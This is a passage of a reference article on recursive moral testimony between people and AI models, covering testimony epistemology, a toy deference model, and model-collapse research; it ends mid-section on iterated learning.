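# Recursive moral testimony between people and AI models

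## How moral views pass from people to models and back

Recursive moral testimony is the passing of moral views from people to AI language models, from the models back to people, and from those people's writing into later models. A language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large amount of writing, nearly all of which was written by people until about 2022. Millions of people now use these models as chat assistants, and some ask them what they ought to do. What those people write afterwards may end up in the text a company uses to train its next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for beliefs of every kind, in which a model learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and learns from them again after its answers have influenced them.

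This circuit is called the loop, and one full turn of it, ending in a newly trained model, is a generation. Human writing is full of moral judgements, and if some of them are correct, a model that imitates the writing will give some correct answers too. A source's moral reliability is the share of its moral judgements that are correct, on whatever account of correctness one assumes. A model's reliability would be inherited in the sense that the model would have it only because the human judgements behind its training text were reliable. Whether present models have any moral reliability is a separate dispute. Recursive moral testimony raises the question of what happens to this reliability over several generations, if the first model inherited any.

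### One turn of the loop

People are more likely to ask a chatbot a question such as whether an adult child owes care to a parent who abused them than to bring it the runaway-trolley puzzles of moral psychology. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) expect people who consult models about morals to ask mainly about obligations to family or about when to put others before themselves.

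Some writers hold that the duty to a parent survives almost anything the parent did, and others that abuse ends it. A middle position is that the child must make sure somebody looks after the parent but need not do so personally. The loop works the same way whichever position is right.

Moral views pass from people to a model when a developer trains it on their writing, along with much other text. A woman then asks the model whether she must take in her father, who beat her throughout her childhood, has had a stroke, and wants to live with her. The model replies that she owes him nothing.

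*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, found that roughly 6% of some 639,000 sampled conversations sought personal guidance, meaning that the user asked what they should do in their own life. The woman's request would count, but the same question in general terms would not, because Anthropic left out requests for general opinions. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and health, careers and money made up 64%, so moral advice proper is probably well below 6% of the sample.

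The model's reply plays the role that moral testimony plays between people. Moral testimony is telling someone that an act or practice is right or wrong, so that they may believe it on the teller's word. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it pure when it comes without supporting reasons, as when someone says only that it is wrong to eat animals. A model may not be able to testify in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines testimony as a speaker's assertion and links assertion to an intention to inform, which a model may lack. But the loop requires only that a reader take the reply as an answer and believe it. The model does not have to know anything either, since Hills notes that trusting testimony can be useful even when it passes on true beliefs but not knowledge.

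What the woman does with the reply matters more. She may weigh the reasons herself, such as whether her father has changed and what his presence would do to her own children. Or she may defer, which means adopting the view because the model holds it, without weighing the reasons. There are degrees in between, including the partial deference that Landes and colleagues describe, in which the adviser's word is one reason for the belief among others. Lange (2025) makes a related distinction in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, arguing that even the output of AI systems more reliable than their users should add to a user's own reasons, not replace them.

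*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a case near the extreme, a cluster of real conversations in which users repeatedly asked a model to approve their spending, dating and substance use. They accepted its verdicts and often adopted its moral language as their own standard, with no independent moral reasoning. One cluster is not enough to establish how common this is, and transcripts in general are a poor guide, since Anthropic could not tell from its own data whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

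Philosophers disagree about whether it is proper to defer to others on moral matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sort them into pessimists, who find something wrong with relying on another's word about morality, and optimists, who think it no worse than relying on another's word about anything else. Their dispute is largely about what the woman ought to do, while the loop depends on what she does and whether the view she ends up with is correct.

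Suppose she defers. A month later she tells a stranger on a forum for estranged children that he owes his mother nothing, and he believes her. These tellings form a testimonial chain, in which each speaker learned the claim from the one before. A chain that carries knowledge normally has an anchor. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the anchor must be a speaker who knows the claim by some other means, such as perception. If the chain passes on directions to a street, for example, someone in it has seen the street. For a moral claim, the nearest equivalent is a person who thought the matter through, perhaps after nursing an abusive parent or refusing to.

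The loop is complete when a developer trains the next model on the forum post. That model may then tell another daughter what the first model told this one. The second daughter cannot know whether the answer originated in a person's own reflection or only in an earlier model's reply.

### The loop in data and the loop in people

AI-influenced text is text that a model wrote, or text by a person whose view a model had shaped. The woman's forum post is the second kind, because she wrote every word herself. If she had asked the model to write the post, it would have been the first kind.

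Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors over 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that about 24% of the pages a web crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, and ranges from 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked. Crawled pages are a main source of training text, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. These figures cover all subjects, so they do not show how much of the moral writing on the web came from models.

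Moral views can pass from one model to another through training data without going through the open web. To make later Claude models less prone to flatter people who asked about relationships, Anthropic built synthetic guidance scenarios, had Claude draft two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written statement of how Claude should behave. Claude's judgement of good advice therefore went into the training of its successors without any user in between, although people had written the standard. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes how, on the public web, people choose which model drafts to publish, and ranking, moderation and data-cleaning systems then select which of them become training text.

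The loop can also run through people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, place it "one step upstream" of the data, because a model has already shaped the human judgement before anyone records it as human. To avoid model-written text, a developer can keep archives from before chatbots, filter out synthetic pages or pay people for new writing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that such measures clean the data but don't undo the model's influence on the people who write it. The woman's forum post would pass any filter, because detectors look for a model's style and she wrote the model's opinion in her own. The 24% estimate therefore leaves out text like hers.

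Their argument is stronger for new writing than for old. An archive from 2015 still records what people thought about abusive parents that year, and later chatbots cannot change it. But it cannot supply new judgements, and if most people who could give them have already consulted a model, paying them to write will not restore their independence. Two sources are independent when one's errors do not make the other's more likely. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also concede that the extent of the problem is unknown. Most studies so far record whether people are willing to consult AI or say they have done so, not whether they rely on its answers for important decisions.

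Some text mixes a person's views with a model's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that models asked to edit human writing significantly alter its meaning, so an essay can express a view that is partly the model's even if the writer never changed her mind. Models can also influence what writers believe. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which writing assistants with a built-in slant shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the attitudes they held afterwards. In such cases, the model's view enters the next round of training text through both the sentences it suggested and whatever the writer later says without its help.

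### A simple model of the loop

A little arithmetic helps to separate the things that matter. The following model is a device of this reference and comes from no published paper. It concerns one moral question, such as the one about the abused child, and uses three quantities:

- r is the share of people who judge the question correctly when they think unaided.
- d is the share of people who defer to the model.
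- m is the share of the model's answers that are correct. A chat assistant can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so m may lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

People who do not defer are right at the rate r, and people who defer are right at the rate m. Human accuracy after one round of advice, h, is therefore

h = (1 − d)r + dm.

People write down what they now believe, and the next model copies it, so the next model's m equals h.

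Suppose that 70% of people would judge correctly on their own (r = 0.7), that half of them defer to the model (d = 0.5), and that the first model is right only half the time (m = 0.5), perhaps because it learned from older writing in which fewer people had the right answer. The share of people who end up with the right answer is then h = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second model is therefore right 60% of the time, the third 65% and the fourth 67.5%, and later models approach 70%. Subtracting r from both sides of the equation gives h − r = d(m − r), so each generation multiplies the gap between the model and unaided human judgement by d.

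| First model (m) | Share deferring (d) | Second model | Third model | Fourth model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.538 | 0.554 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Accuracy of successive models when r = 0.7.*

As long as anyone judges unaided, the first model's accuracy eventually stops mattering, whether it was excellent or poor. In the meantime, people who would have been right 70% of the time alone are right only 60% of the time after the first round of advice. Heavy deference makes the first model's influence fade more slowly. With nine people in ten deferring, the model is still right only about 63% of the time after ten turns. With universal deference, accuracy stays at 50% forever, because every chain of testimony leads back to the first model and none to a living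 person's own judgment.

These results rest on assumptions that are all open to challenge. One is that the next model reproduces exactly the mix of views that people hold. A model that garbled some of them, or always gave the majority's answer, would behave differently. Another is that each model learns only from the newest writing. The results also assume that people defer as readily to a bad model as to a good one, and that those who defer would have judged no better or worse than the rest. Finally, they assume that nobody weighs the model's reasons and is partly persuaded.

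The result depends most on the assumption that r stays fixed. This assumption guarantees a supply of people whose judgement no model has influenced, which Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt. If the people who think for themselves grew up reading AI-influenced text, r may move towards m, and the pull towards 0.7 weakens or vanishes.

Published models of the loop are more detailed. The closest, in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025), simulates a population of 1,000. Each person can try to learn the best behaviour alone, with a 66% chance of success and a small penalty, or learn it from another person or an AI system without the penalty. After every step, the AI's accuracy is reset to the population's average, which is the same copying rule as above. The simulated world occasionally changes, and people who have learned the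 right behaviour are more likely to survive. In the long run, the population does no better with the AI than if everyone learned alone. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) uses degrees of belief instead of right and wrong answers. People average the opinions of those they know, while an AI pools the population's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Both papers deal with facts about the world, and in Collins and colleagues' model a person learning alone can discover the right behaviour by trying things out. It is much harder to say whether there is a comparable way to learn about the duty to an abusive parent.

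### Five views of the outcome

There are five main views of what the loop does to whatever moral reliability the first model inherited.

- It survives, because a correct judgement can pass through any number of tellings and remain correct.
- It decays, because every round of copying loses something, and uncommon judgements tend to go first.
- It may persist while agreement between people and models stops being evidence, because both are repeating a common source.
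- It gives way to fixed error, as Qiu and colleagues fear, because people take the model's echo of their own beliefs for independent support and grow too confident to change their minds.
- It improves, because models can pool the judgements of many people, and people can pass on the better answers and drop the worse.

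## The view that moral reliability survives the loop

Repeating a correct claim does not make it incorrect. Directions to the station still work at fourth hand, as long as nobody garbled them. The same holds for the judgement that an adult child owes nothing to a parent who beat her. If the first writer to reach it was right, so is everyone who accepts it from that writer, however many models and forum posts lie in between. By the same reasoning, if human writing gives the right answer to 70% of moral questions, the models descended from it will too, whether after one generation or twenty.

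The argument assumes faithful copying, and only experiments can show how faithfully real models copy. But some objections would apply even if the copying were perfect. A model may know nothing about morality, in which case it seems to have no moral knowledge to pass on. The loop can also return a claim to the person who first made it, and she may mistake this for confirmation.

### Whether every speaker has to know

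On the transmission view of testimony, a speaker who knows something shares that knowledge with a hearer by telling her. Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, split the view into two claims. The first is that the word of an authority who knows is enough to put a hearer in a position to know, provided she has no good reason to doubt it. The second is that a hearer can get knowledge from testimony only if the speaker, or someone else in the testimonial chain, has it. The second claim is a problem for models, since knowledge is usually thought to involve belief and a model may have no beliefs.

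How much of a problem the loop poses depends on which speakers must have knowledge for the hearer to gain it. *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* (Baggio, 2025) examines a strict counter-closure principle, on which a hearer who knows something solely from a speaker's word can know it only if that speaker does. Closure principles extend knowledge from the premises of an inference to its conclusion, while counter-closure principles go from the conclusion to the premises, or from the hearer to the speaker. A weaker principle requires only that the first speaker in the chain know.

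The woman who asked about her father cannot, under the strict principle, learn from a model that she owes him nothing, however many wise people wrote the text behind the reply, but the weaker principle lets her learn it if the chain began with someone who knew. It is not obvious who that person would be, because a model's answer usually draws on thousands of writers, some of whom believed the opposite.

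The best-known argument against both principles is a case devised by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. A creationist teacher rejects the theory of evolution but thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports. She prepares accurate lessons from reliable sources, and her pupils believe what she tells them. They seem to know that modern humans evolved from earlier species, although their teacher doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Lackey concludes that gaining knowledge from testimony depends on whether the speaker's statement is reliable, not on whether the speaker believes it. On her view, testimony can generate knowledge as well as transmit it.

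Defenders of the weaker principle can answer that the biologists behind the teacher's lessons knew the facts she taught. Peter Graham's variant, which Jäger and Shackel describe, has no such experts. On a field trip, the creationist teacher finds a dinosaur fossil in an area where nobody had known that dinosaurs lived. She tells her pupils, without believing it, that dinosaurs once lived there. If the pupils now know this, they are the first in the chain to know it.

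Both cases depend on the teacher lacking the belief. Some philosophers hold that a person who has sufficient evidence for a claim and appreciates its force already believes it, whatever she says. Jäger and Shackel therefore argue for generation using probabilities instead of stories. In their example, knowledge requires a degree of belief of at least 80%. A hearer starts out about 73% confident of a claim, or odds of 8 to 3. A speaker whom she regards as an authority is only 60% confident, or 3 to 2. When the hearer treats the speaker's view as new evidence, she multiplies the odds and gets 24 to 6, which is 80%. She has now reached the threshold, which neither of them had met before, and she knows the claim if her belief meets the other conditions for knowledge.

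This is good news for chains that run through an uncertain speaker, but it depends heavily on the evidence being fresh. If the hearer's 73% came from an earlier model that had learned from the same writing, multiplying the odds would count the same evidence twice.

Jäger and Shackel also reject Lackey's idea that the words alone matter. They argue that testimony normally informs people by revealing what the speaker thinks. But their account allows a speaker to inform people without believing her own statement, as long as the hearer takes her to be a reliable reporter of the subject. A model could inform people under the same condition.

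Lackey's view admits models more directly, but it requires their statements to be reliable, and they may not be. In another of her cases, Fred has excellent reasons to trust his friend Helen, who assures him that Pauline is an authority on wild birds. Pauline correctly tells him that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird, but she is incompetent and believes this out of wishful thinking. Lackey denies that Fred gains knowledge, because Pauline's statement was not reliably produced. A model that is right about half of the moral questions people ask it would be in Pauline's position, even when its answer was correct and its user had good reasons to trust it.

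Baggio applies Lackey's reasoning to AI. In his main example, a fictional system called HealthBot-X examines the records of a man who has had muscle weakness and pain for five years. It suggests a rare neurological disorder and recommends an antibody test, and the man's doctors confirm the diagnosis. The system has no beliefs, but Baggio argues that it is in the same position as the creationist teacher, so anyone who thinks she gives her pupils knowledge should also think the system gives the doctors knowledge.

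Baggio considers the objection that the teacher and the system are mere conduits for the real source, which is the textbook or the medical data. Following Lackey, he replies that the textbook's author might also have been a disbeliever, and that nobody would call the teacher a mere conduit if she believed her own lessons. A harder objection is that a machine cannot testify at all, because it intends nothing and nobody can hold it responsible. Baggio answers by comparing the system to a heart, which follows no rules and deserves no blame, yet works well or badly depending on whether it pumps blood reliably. He argues that people can likewise judge an AI system by whether its outputs are accurate and consistent. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis in social epistemology, more cautiously proposes that theorists treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers without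 claiming that they are.

The comparison with medicine is weaker for moral advice. The doctors could run an antibody test, and years of such results would show whether HealthBot-X worked well. A reply from Claude could meet Anthropic's written standard and still be wrong about what a daughter owes her father, if the standard was wrong. Baggio's argument shows that a model without beliefs can be a link in a chain of knowledge, but not that any present model is reliable enough about morality to be one.

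Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, argues that the reliability of testimony has to come from a source other than testimony. He imagines a country where everyone is blind and people tell each other practically everything they know. They will never learn from one another that blood is red, because nobody there has ever seen it. Horvath accepts that Lackey's teacher can inform her pupils, but he says the example is persuasive because she worked from reliable sources. He therefore relaxes the anchor requirement so that someone in the chain must have had access to a reliable source other than testimony, but need not have believed what it showed.

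Horvath describes an exception to his own rule. A freak cosmic event causes a man to say that sound waves of certain frequencies occur, and his speech produces those waves. The listener gains knowledge although the speaker had no source for it. Moral claims do not work this way, since telling someone that she owes her father nothing does not make it true. Horvath's requirement therefore still applies to the loop. If someone once had a way of finding out about the duty to an abusive parent other than being told, a model can pass on the result, and so can later models.

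Pessimists about moral testimony raise a broader doubt. Stephen Wright's *Trust in the Normative Domain* suggests that they can best explain their view by saying that moral testimony is not a source of knowledge in the way other testimony is. If they are right, no chain of testimony can pass on moral knowledge, whether or not it includes a model. It could still pass on correct moral beliefs, which is all that moral reliability requires.

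### A claim that comes back to its author

Suppose a newer model is trained on the woman's forum post. A year later she asks that model about her father again, and it tells her that she owes him nothing. That answer reflects, however slightly, her own opinion.

Wright (2016), in *Circular testimony*, studies a simpler version of the loop, without machines. Agatha sees from her window that Jesus College is on fire. She telephones Francesca, who tells Anna, who texts Stacy, and each readily believes what she is told. Stacy then rings Agatha to tell her that Jesus College is on fire. Wright holds that this call leaves Agatha no better justified than she was at the window. He compares her to Charlie, who measures the temperature of a liquid with a gauge and a screen. Both read 19°C, but the screen gives Charlie no further support for his belief because, unknown to him, it only repeats the gauge's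 reading.

This verdict is awkward for internalists about testimony, who hold that a hearer's justification depends entirely on reasons she can access by reflection. Agatha trusts her friend Stacy and has no idea that Stacy's report began with Agatha herself. As far as Agatha can tell, she has gained a second witness, so an internalist seems bound to say that her justification has grown. Wright thinks it hasn't, because of how the report reached her, which she cannot discover by reflection.

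Egeland (2018), in *Epistemic Internalism and Testimonial Justification*, defends the internalist by separating three things that are often all called "justification". Justification itself depends on a person's own reasons. Warrant is whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, and entitlement depends mainly on how reliably a person's way of forming beliefs leads to the truth in her normal surroundings. His example is two ten-year-old boys at boarding schools that their pupils could not tell apart. The teachers at both schools are honest and teach the same things, but the lessons are almost always true in one boy's surroundings and usually false in the other's. Egeland argues that the boys are equally justified in believing their teachers, although only one of them is learning much about the world.

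Egeland then says the same of Agatha. Stacy's call gives her another reason, and so more justification, but no more warrant or entitlement. Wright had anticipated this kind of reply. He holds that people intuitively think Agatha's position has not improved in any respect. Egeland disagrees, since someone with an extra reason for a belief is at least less open to blame for holding it.

Egeland may be right about blame, but he concedes the point that matters for moral reliability. He and Wright agree that Stacy's call doesn't make Agatha's belief more likely to be knowledge. Egeland even allows that the call could reduce her entitlement, because a belief based partly on unchecked rumours may come from a less reliable process than one based on eyesight alone. He and Wright disagree about whether to call what she has gained "justification".

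The case also supports the view that reliability survives. Agatha saw the fire, so her belief is as accurate after Stacy's call as before it, and so are the beliefs of everyone in between. The circularity does harm here only if Agatha becomes more certain than one look through a window warrants. The woman with the forum post is in a worse position than Agatha only because she did not reach her view herself. She deferred to the first model, so the later model's agreement traces back through her to the first model's view.

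In a second version of Wright's story, Francesca considers whether Agatha might be lying or mistaken before passing the news on, and Anna and Stacy think just as carefully about what they hear. Wright allows that Stacy's call might now give Agatha additional justification, and that one critical listener might be enough. Several people judging independently may catch mistakes that a single person would miss.

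Suppose, for illustration, that a claim starts with a 70% chance of being correct, and that a careful listener passes on 90% of correct claims and 60% of mistaken ones. If one such listener passes the claim on, the chance that it is correct rises to about 78%. If three do, and their mistakes are independent, it rises to about 89%. If listeners pass on everything, the chance stays at 70% however many of them there are, because a claim's return is evidence that it is correct only if it might not have returned.

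Moral claims may be better suited to this sort of checking than reports of fires. Francesca cannot see the college, so she can only consider how trustworthy Agatha is. Someone who reads that a daughter owes her abusive father nothing can test the claim itself against cases she knows, and ask whether she would still accept it if the father had reformed. How much support a claim gains as it goes round the loop therefore depends on how many readers test it and how many defer. A model that merely reproduces the views in its training text adds no check of its own, just as Charlie's screen adds none.

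### Testimony as the only foundation

Everything so far has assumed that somebody at the start of the chain could judge the question without being told the answer. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, asks whether moral beliefs could be justified even if nobody could do this. On the view he calls testimonial foundationalism, being told that an act is wrong justifies a person in believing it, without further evidence about the speaker, and testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. Jones argues that philosophers have dismissed this view too quickly, but he does not claim that it is true.

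Jones's main argument concerns children, whom parents teach morality largely by talking, as when they tell a toddler not to be cruel to the cat. If people could reach moral truths by intuition alone, as some think they do in mathematics, we would expect to find moral prodigies as well as mathematical ones. Yet no ten-year-old has written a great work of ethics, and nobody goes to children for moral advice. He argues that testimonial foundationalism predicts this, because children have not yet been told enough.

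The argument is suggestive but does not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that children lack experience as well as instruction. A ten-year-old has never had to choose between her own family's safety and a sick parent's need, and more instruction would not obviously make up for that. Jones considers a similar reply and finds it odd that intuition would need experience in morality but not in mathematics. The difference is less odd if moral questions are largely about how people's lives go.

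The standard objection to testimonial foundationalism concerns the first person ever to make a moral claim, whom Jones calls Ugg. Ugg tells his companion Grugg that it is wrong to harm fellow cave dwellers. For Grugg to learn this from Ugg, Ugg must apparently know it already. But nobody had told Ugg, and testimonial foundationalism allows no other way for him to be justified in believing it.

Jones replies that the objection presupposes the transmission view. If Lackey is right that testimony can generate knowledge, Grugg can gain knowledge from Ugg that Ugg never had. Jones borrows Lackey's case of Hans to show that the speaker needs no justification either. A hospital has wrongly told Hans that his brain surgery will make him hallucinate trees. Hans sees a real tree in the park and mentions it to his friend Bruno, who has heard nothing about the surgery. Hans's belief is unjustified because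 he has strong reason to distrust his eyes, but Bruno's seems justified. Jones concludes that Ugg only needs to be reliable to give Grugg knowledge.

Hans is reliable about trees because his eyes are working, and the creationist teacher is reliable about evolution because of the research behind her sources. Something connects each speaker to the facts, even though neither trusts it. Ugg's story includes no such connection to the moral facts. Jones answers that every theory of moral knowledge needs an account of why moral beliefs should match moral facts, and that a testimonial foundationalist can use whichever account turns out best, such as David Enoch's proposal of a pre-established harmony between the two. This is a fair reply, but it means that the reliability of the whole chain depends on something other than testimony.

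Testimonial foundationalism also faces a difficulty that Jones calls justification laundering. Someone makes a moral claim without any justification, and the claim passes through other people and eventually comes back to her as testimony. Since testimony justifies belief on this view, she is now justified in believing what she originally made up. This can easily happen in the loop between people and AI models. A person who posts a baseless opinion about what children owe their parents may later read it in a calm, balanced paragraph from a model and have no way of recognising it as hers.

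Jones accepts that this looks like bootstrapping, but replies that rival theories allow much the same. According to coherentism, beliefs are justified when they fit together. Someone with conflicting beliefs could therefore drop one at random and become justified in holding the rest, without learning anything about the world.

The two cases do share a fault, since in both a person becomes justified without any new contact with the facts. Laundering is easier, however, because the coherentist has to give something up and what remains must be coherent, while the launderer can keep any claim, provided that someone repeats it to her and she has no reason to doubt them. Ordinary conversation offers some protection, because a person who discovers that her friend is only repeating her own words has a reason to discount them. A model's reply usually includes no record of whose words went into it,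 so a user is much less likely to make that discovery. If coherentism does permit the same kind of justification, that may be as much an objection to coherentism as a defense of testimonial foundationalism.

Wright's treatment of Agatha suggests a stricter answer, on which a claim that comes back through listeners who never questioned it justifies nothing new. Jones's answer is closer to Egeland's. He ends by dividing the theory of moral knowledge into two projects, one asking what justifies moral beliefs and the other asking whether those beliefs are reliable. Laundering seems hard to accept if justification must guarantee a connection with the truth, but less so if justification concerns only what a person may reasonably believe, given what others have told her.

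On that division, the loop could keep moral beliefs justified indefinitely. Two societies might use the same kinds of model in the same way and trust them for the same reasons. In one, the writing that trained the first model was mostly right about what children owe to parents who abused them, and in the other it was mostly wrong. Each generation faithfully repeats what it learned. After twenty generations, the people in both societies are equally justified, like Egeland's two schoolboys, but only those in the first are mostly right, and neither group could learn from its models which society it lives in.

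## The view that moral reliability decays with each generation

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke argued that testimony gets weaker as it moves away from its source. A credible man who vouches for something he knows gives good proof. A second man who repeats his report gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats what the second said gives weaker proof still. Locke noted that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as evidence but not a copy of that copy.

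If each teller has a 95% chance of passing a claim on intact, the claim has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving ten tellings and about a 36% chance of surviving twenty. David Hume objected in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that an argument of this kind would also imply that the evidence for ancient history has worn away by now, since it reached us through a very long series of copies. Yet nobody doubts that Julius Caesar existed. Hume's answer was that the steps are all alike and depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so anyone who trusts one step has no reason to distrust the next.

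Hume's answer works when copying is nearly perfect. If each copyist garbles one claim in 10,000, about 90% of claims are still intact after a thousand successive copies. The decay view holds that moral claims passed back and forth between people and models are copied much less faithfully than printed text, and that the errors damage some moral views more than others.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and accuracy when developers train successive models on the output of earlier ones. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses information about the rare parts of the original data, from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles that data and varies much less.

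They trace collapse to three sources of error:

- Statistical error comes from learning from a limited sample, which may by chance leave out something rare. It is the main source, and it disappears as the sample grows without limit.
- Expressivity error arises when a model is too simple to represent the data. Their example is a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. If most writers thought either that the woman owed her father full care or that she owed him nothing, a model that could represent only one central opinion would put it somewhere in between, where few of the writers stood.
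- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some patterns over others even when the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough.

To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original articles less well. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

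The later models also produced some text that the first model would never have produced. Collapse can therefore add new content as well as remove old content. A moral equivalent would be a moral view that no human writer had ever held.

OPT-125m is tiny by present standards, and the researchers generated its text by searching for highly probable continuations, which would make rare wording rarer even if the model were perfect. But the pattern also appears in larger models. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran two seven-billion-parameter models through ten generations, with 50,000 generated passages per generation. In one, LLaMA-2, they sorted sentence constructions into four groups by frequency and measured the variety within each group by its entropy. By the tenth generation, the rarest group had kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common group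 88%. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely grammatical ones.

Both experiments measured language, not moral verdicts. They make it likely that rare moral views would disappear first if developers trained each model only on the previous model's output, but they don't show how quickly those views would disappear.

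### Losing a view by chance

Suppose that 1% of texts about abusive parents express the view that the duty of care falls on the relatives who knew of the abuse and did nothing. A developer trains the next model on 100 of these texts, chosen at random. The chance that none of the 100 expresses the view is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 texts, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Under replacement, where each generation's text replaces the old text, copying cannot bring the view back once no text expresses it.

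Common views can vanish too, although more slowly. Suppose 70% of texts give the right answer to a question and 30% give the wrong one, and every model exactly reproduces the proportions in its sample. The right answer's share will still vary by chance from sample to sample, perhaps 73% in one and 68% in the next. These differences accumulate until only one view is left, and after that nothing changes. Shumailov and colleagues show that a view's chance of being the one left equals its original share. The right answer therefore has a 70% chance of becoming unanimous and a 30% chance of disappearing.

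Average accuracy does not fall. Models began by answering each of 100 such questions correctly 70% of the time, and they end by answering about 70 of them correctly every time and about 30 wrongly every time. Their answers to a given question no longer vary. At the start, someone who asked a model the same question twice might have noticed that the answers differed and thought about the question for herself.

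This process is very slow when samples are large. A standard approximation from population genetics, where the same mathematics describes how gene variants spread by chance, gives about 120 generations for the 70–30 split to become unanimous with samples of 100 texts. The time grows in proportion to the sample, so a million texts would take more than a million generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers consider this kind of collapse too slow to be a practical concern. The paper's own image models deteriorated much faster in another way, as their pictures grew less varied until the models could only copy their training images. But chance alone seriously threatens only the moral views that a handful of texts express, not those that thousands of people have written down.

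### Small errors in one direction

The simple model of the loop assumed that each new model reproduces people's views exactly. Suppose instead that each new model loses a share e of the correct answers, turning them into wrong ones. As before, r is the share of people who judge correctly unaided, d is the share who defer, and m is the model's accuracy. The next model's accuracy is then

(1 − e)[(1 − d)r + dm].

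In the long run accuracy stops changing, and setting this expression equal to m gives the value at which it settles:

m* = (1 − e)(1 − d)r / (1 − (1 − e)d).

With r = 0.7 and e = 0.05, so that copying spoils one correct answer in twenty, m* is 0.665 if nobody defers, 0.633 if half of people defer, and 0.459 if nine in ten do. In the last case, only about 48% of people end up right, although 70% would have been right on their own.

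When people defer to AI models, small errors accumulate because later models learn from judgements that already contain them. If nobody defers, every model learns from fresh human judgement, and only the latest round of copying introduces errors. If nine in ten people defer, most of what a model learns from already contains errors from earlier rounds. If everybody defers, each generation is a twentieth less accurate than the last, and accuracy approaches zero.

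| Share deferring (d) | Exact copying | 5% of correct answers lost | 5% of all answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.665 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.664 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.459 | 0.595 |

*Long-run accuracy of the models when r = 0.7.*

Much of the decline depends on the assumption that errors only turn right answers into wrong ones. In the last column, each new model instead reverses 5% of all answers, so it corrects some mistakes by accident. Accuracy falls less, and would fall no lower than 50% even with universal deference.

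The closest published result concerns diffusion models, which generate images. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) train each generation on an unlabelled mixture of fresh data and the previous model's output. If each generation's error is small, the total departure from the real data is roughly a discounted sum of all the errors so far. With a share α of fresh data, an error from k generations ago has a weight of (1 − α)^(2k). An error from two generations ago therefore keeps about 6% of its weight when half the data are fresh, and about 66% when a tenth are fresh. Fresh data have the same role here as unaided judgement in the formula above.

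One possible cause of one-way error is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, low temperatures remove rare content from generated text, and so from the next training set. Temperature applies to one word or word fragment at a time, but if it applied to whole verdicts, a temperature of 0.5 would square the odds between two answers. A 70–30 split would become about 84–16 after one generation, 97–3 after two and 99.9–0.1 after three, a much faster shift than chance would produce. This would always favor the majority view, raising accuracy on questions where most writers are right and reducing it nearly to zero where most are wrong.

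### Drift towards the learner's prior

Copying errors may also have a direction because of what the learner was already inclined to believe. Cognitive scientists have long studied how languages change using iterated learning, a process in which each learner learns from what the previous learner produced. Guo and colleagues build on a theorem about chains of Bayesian learners that Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before it has any evidence, and combines it with the evidence to get new probabilities, called the posterior.

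In these chains, each learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by posterior probability, and uses it to produce the next learner's evidence. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, wherever the chain starts, how often learners hold each hypothesis eventually matches its probability under the prior they all share.

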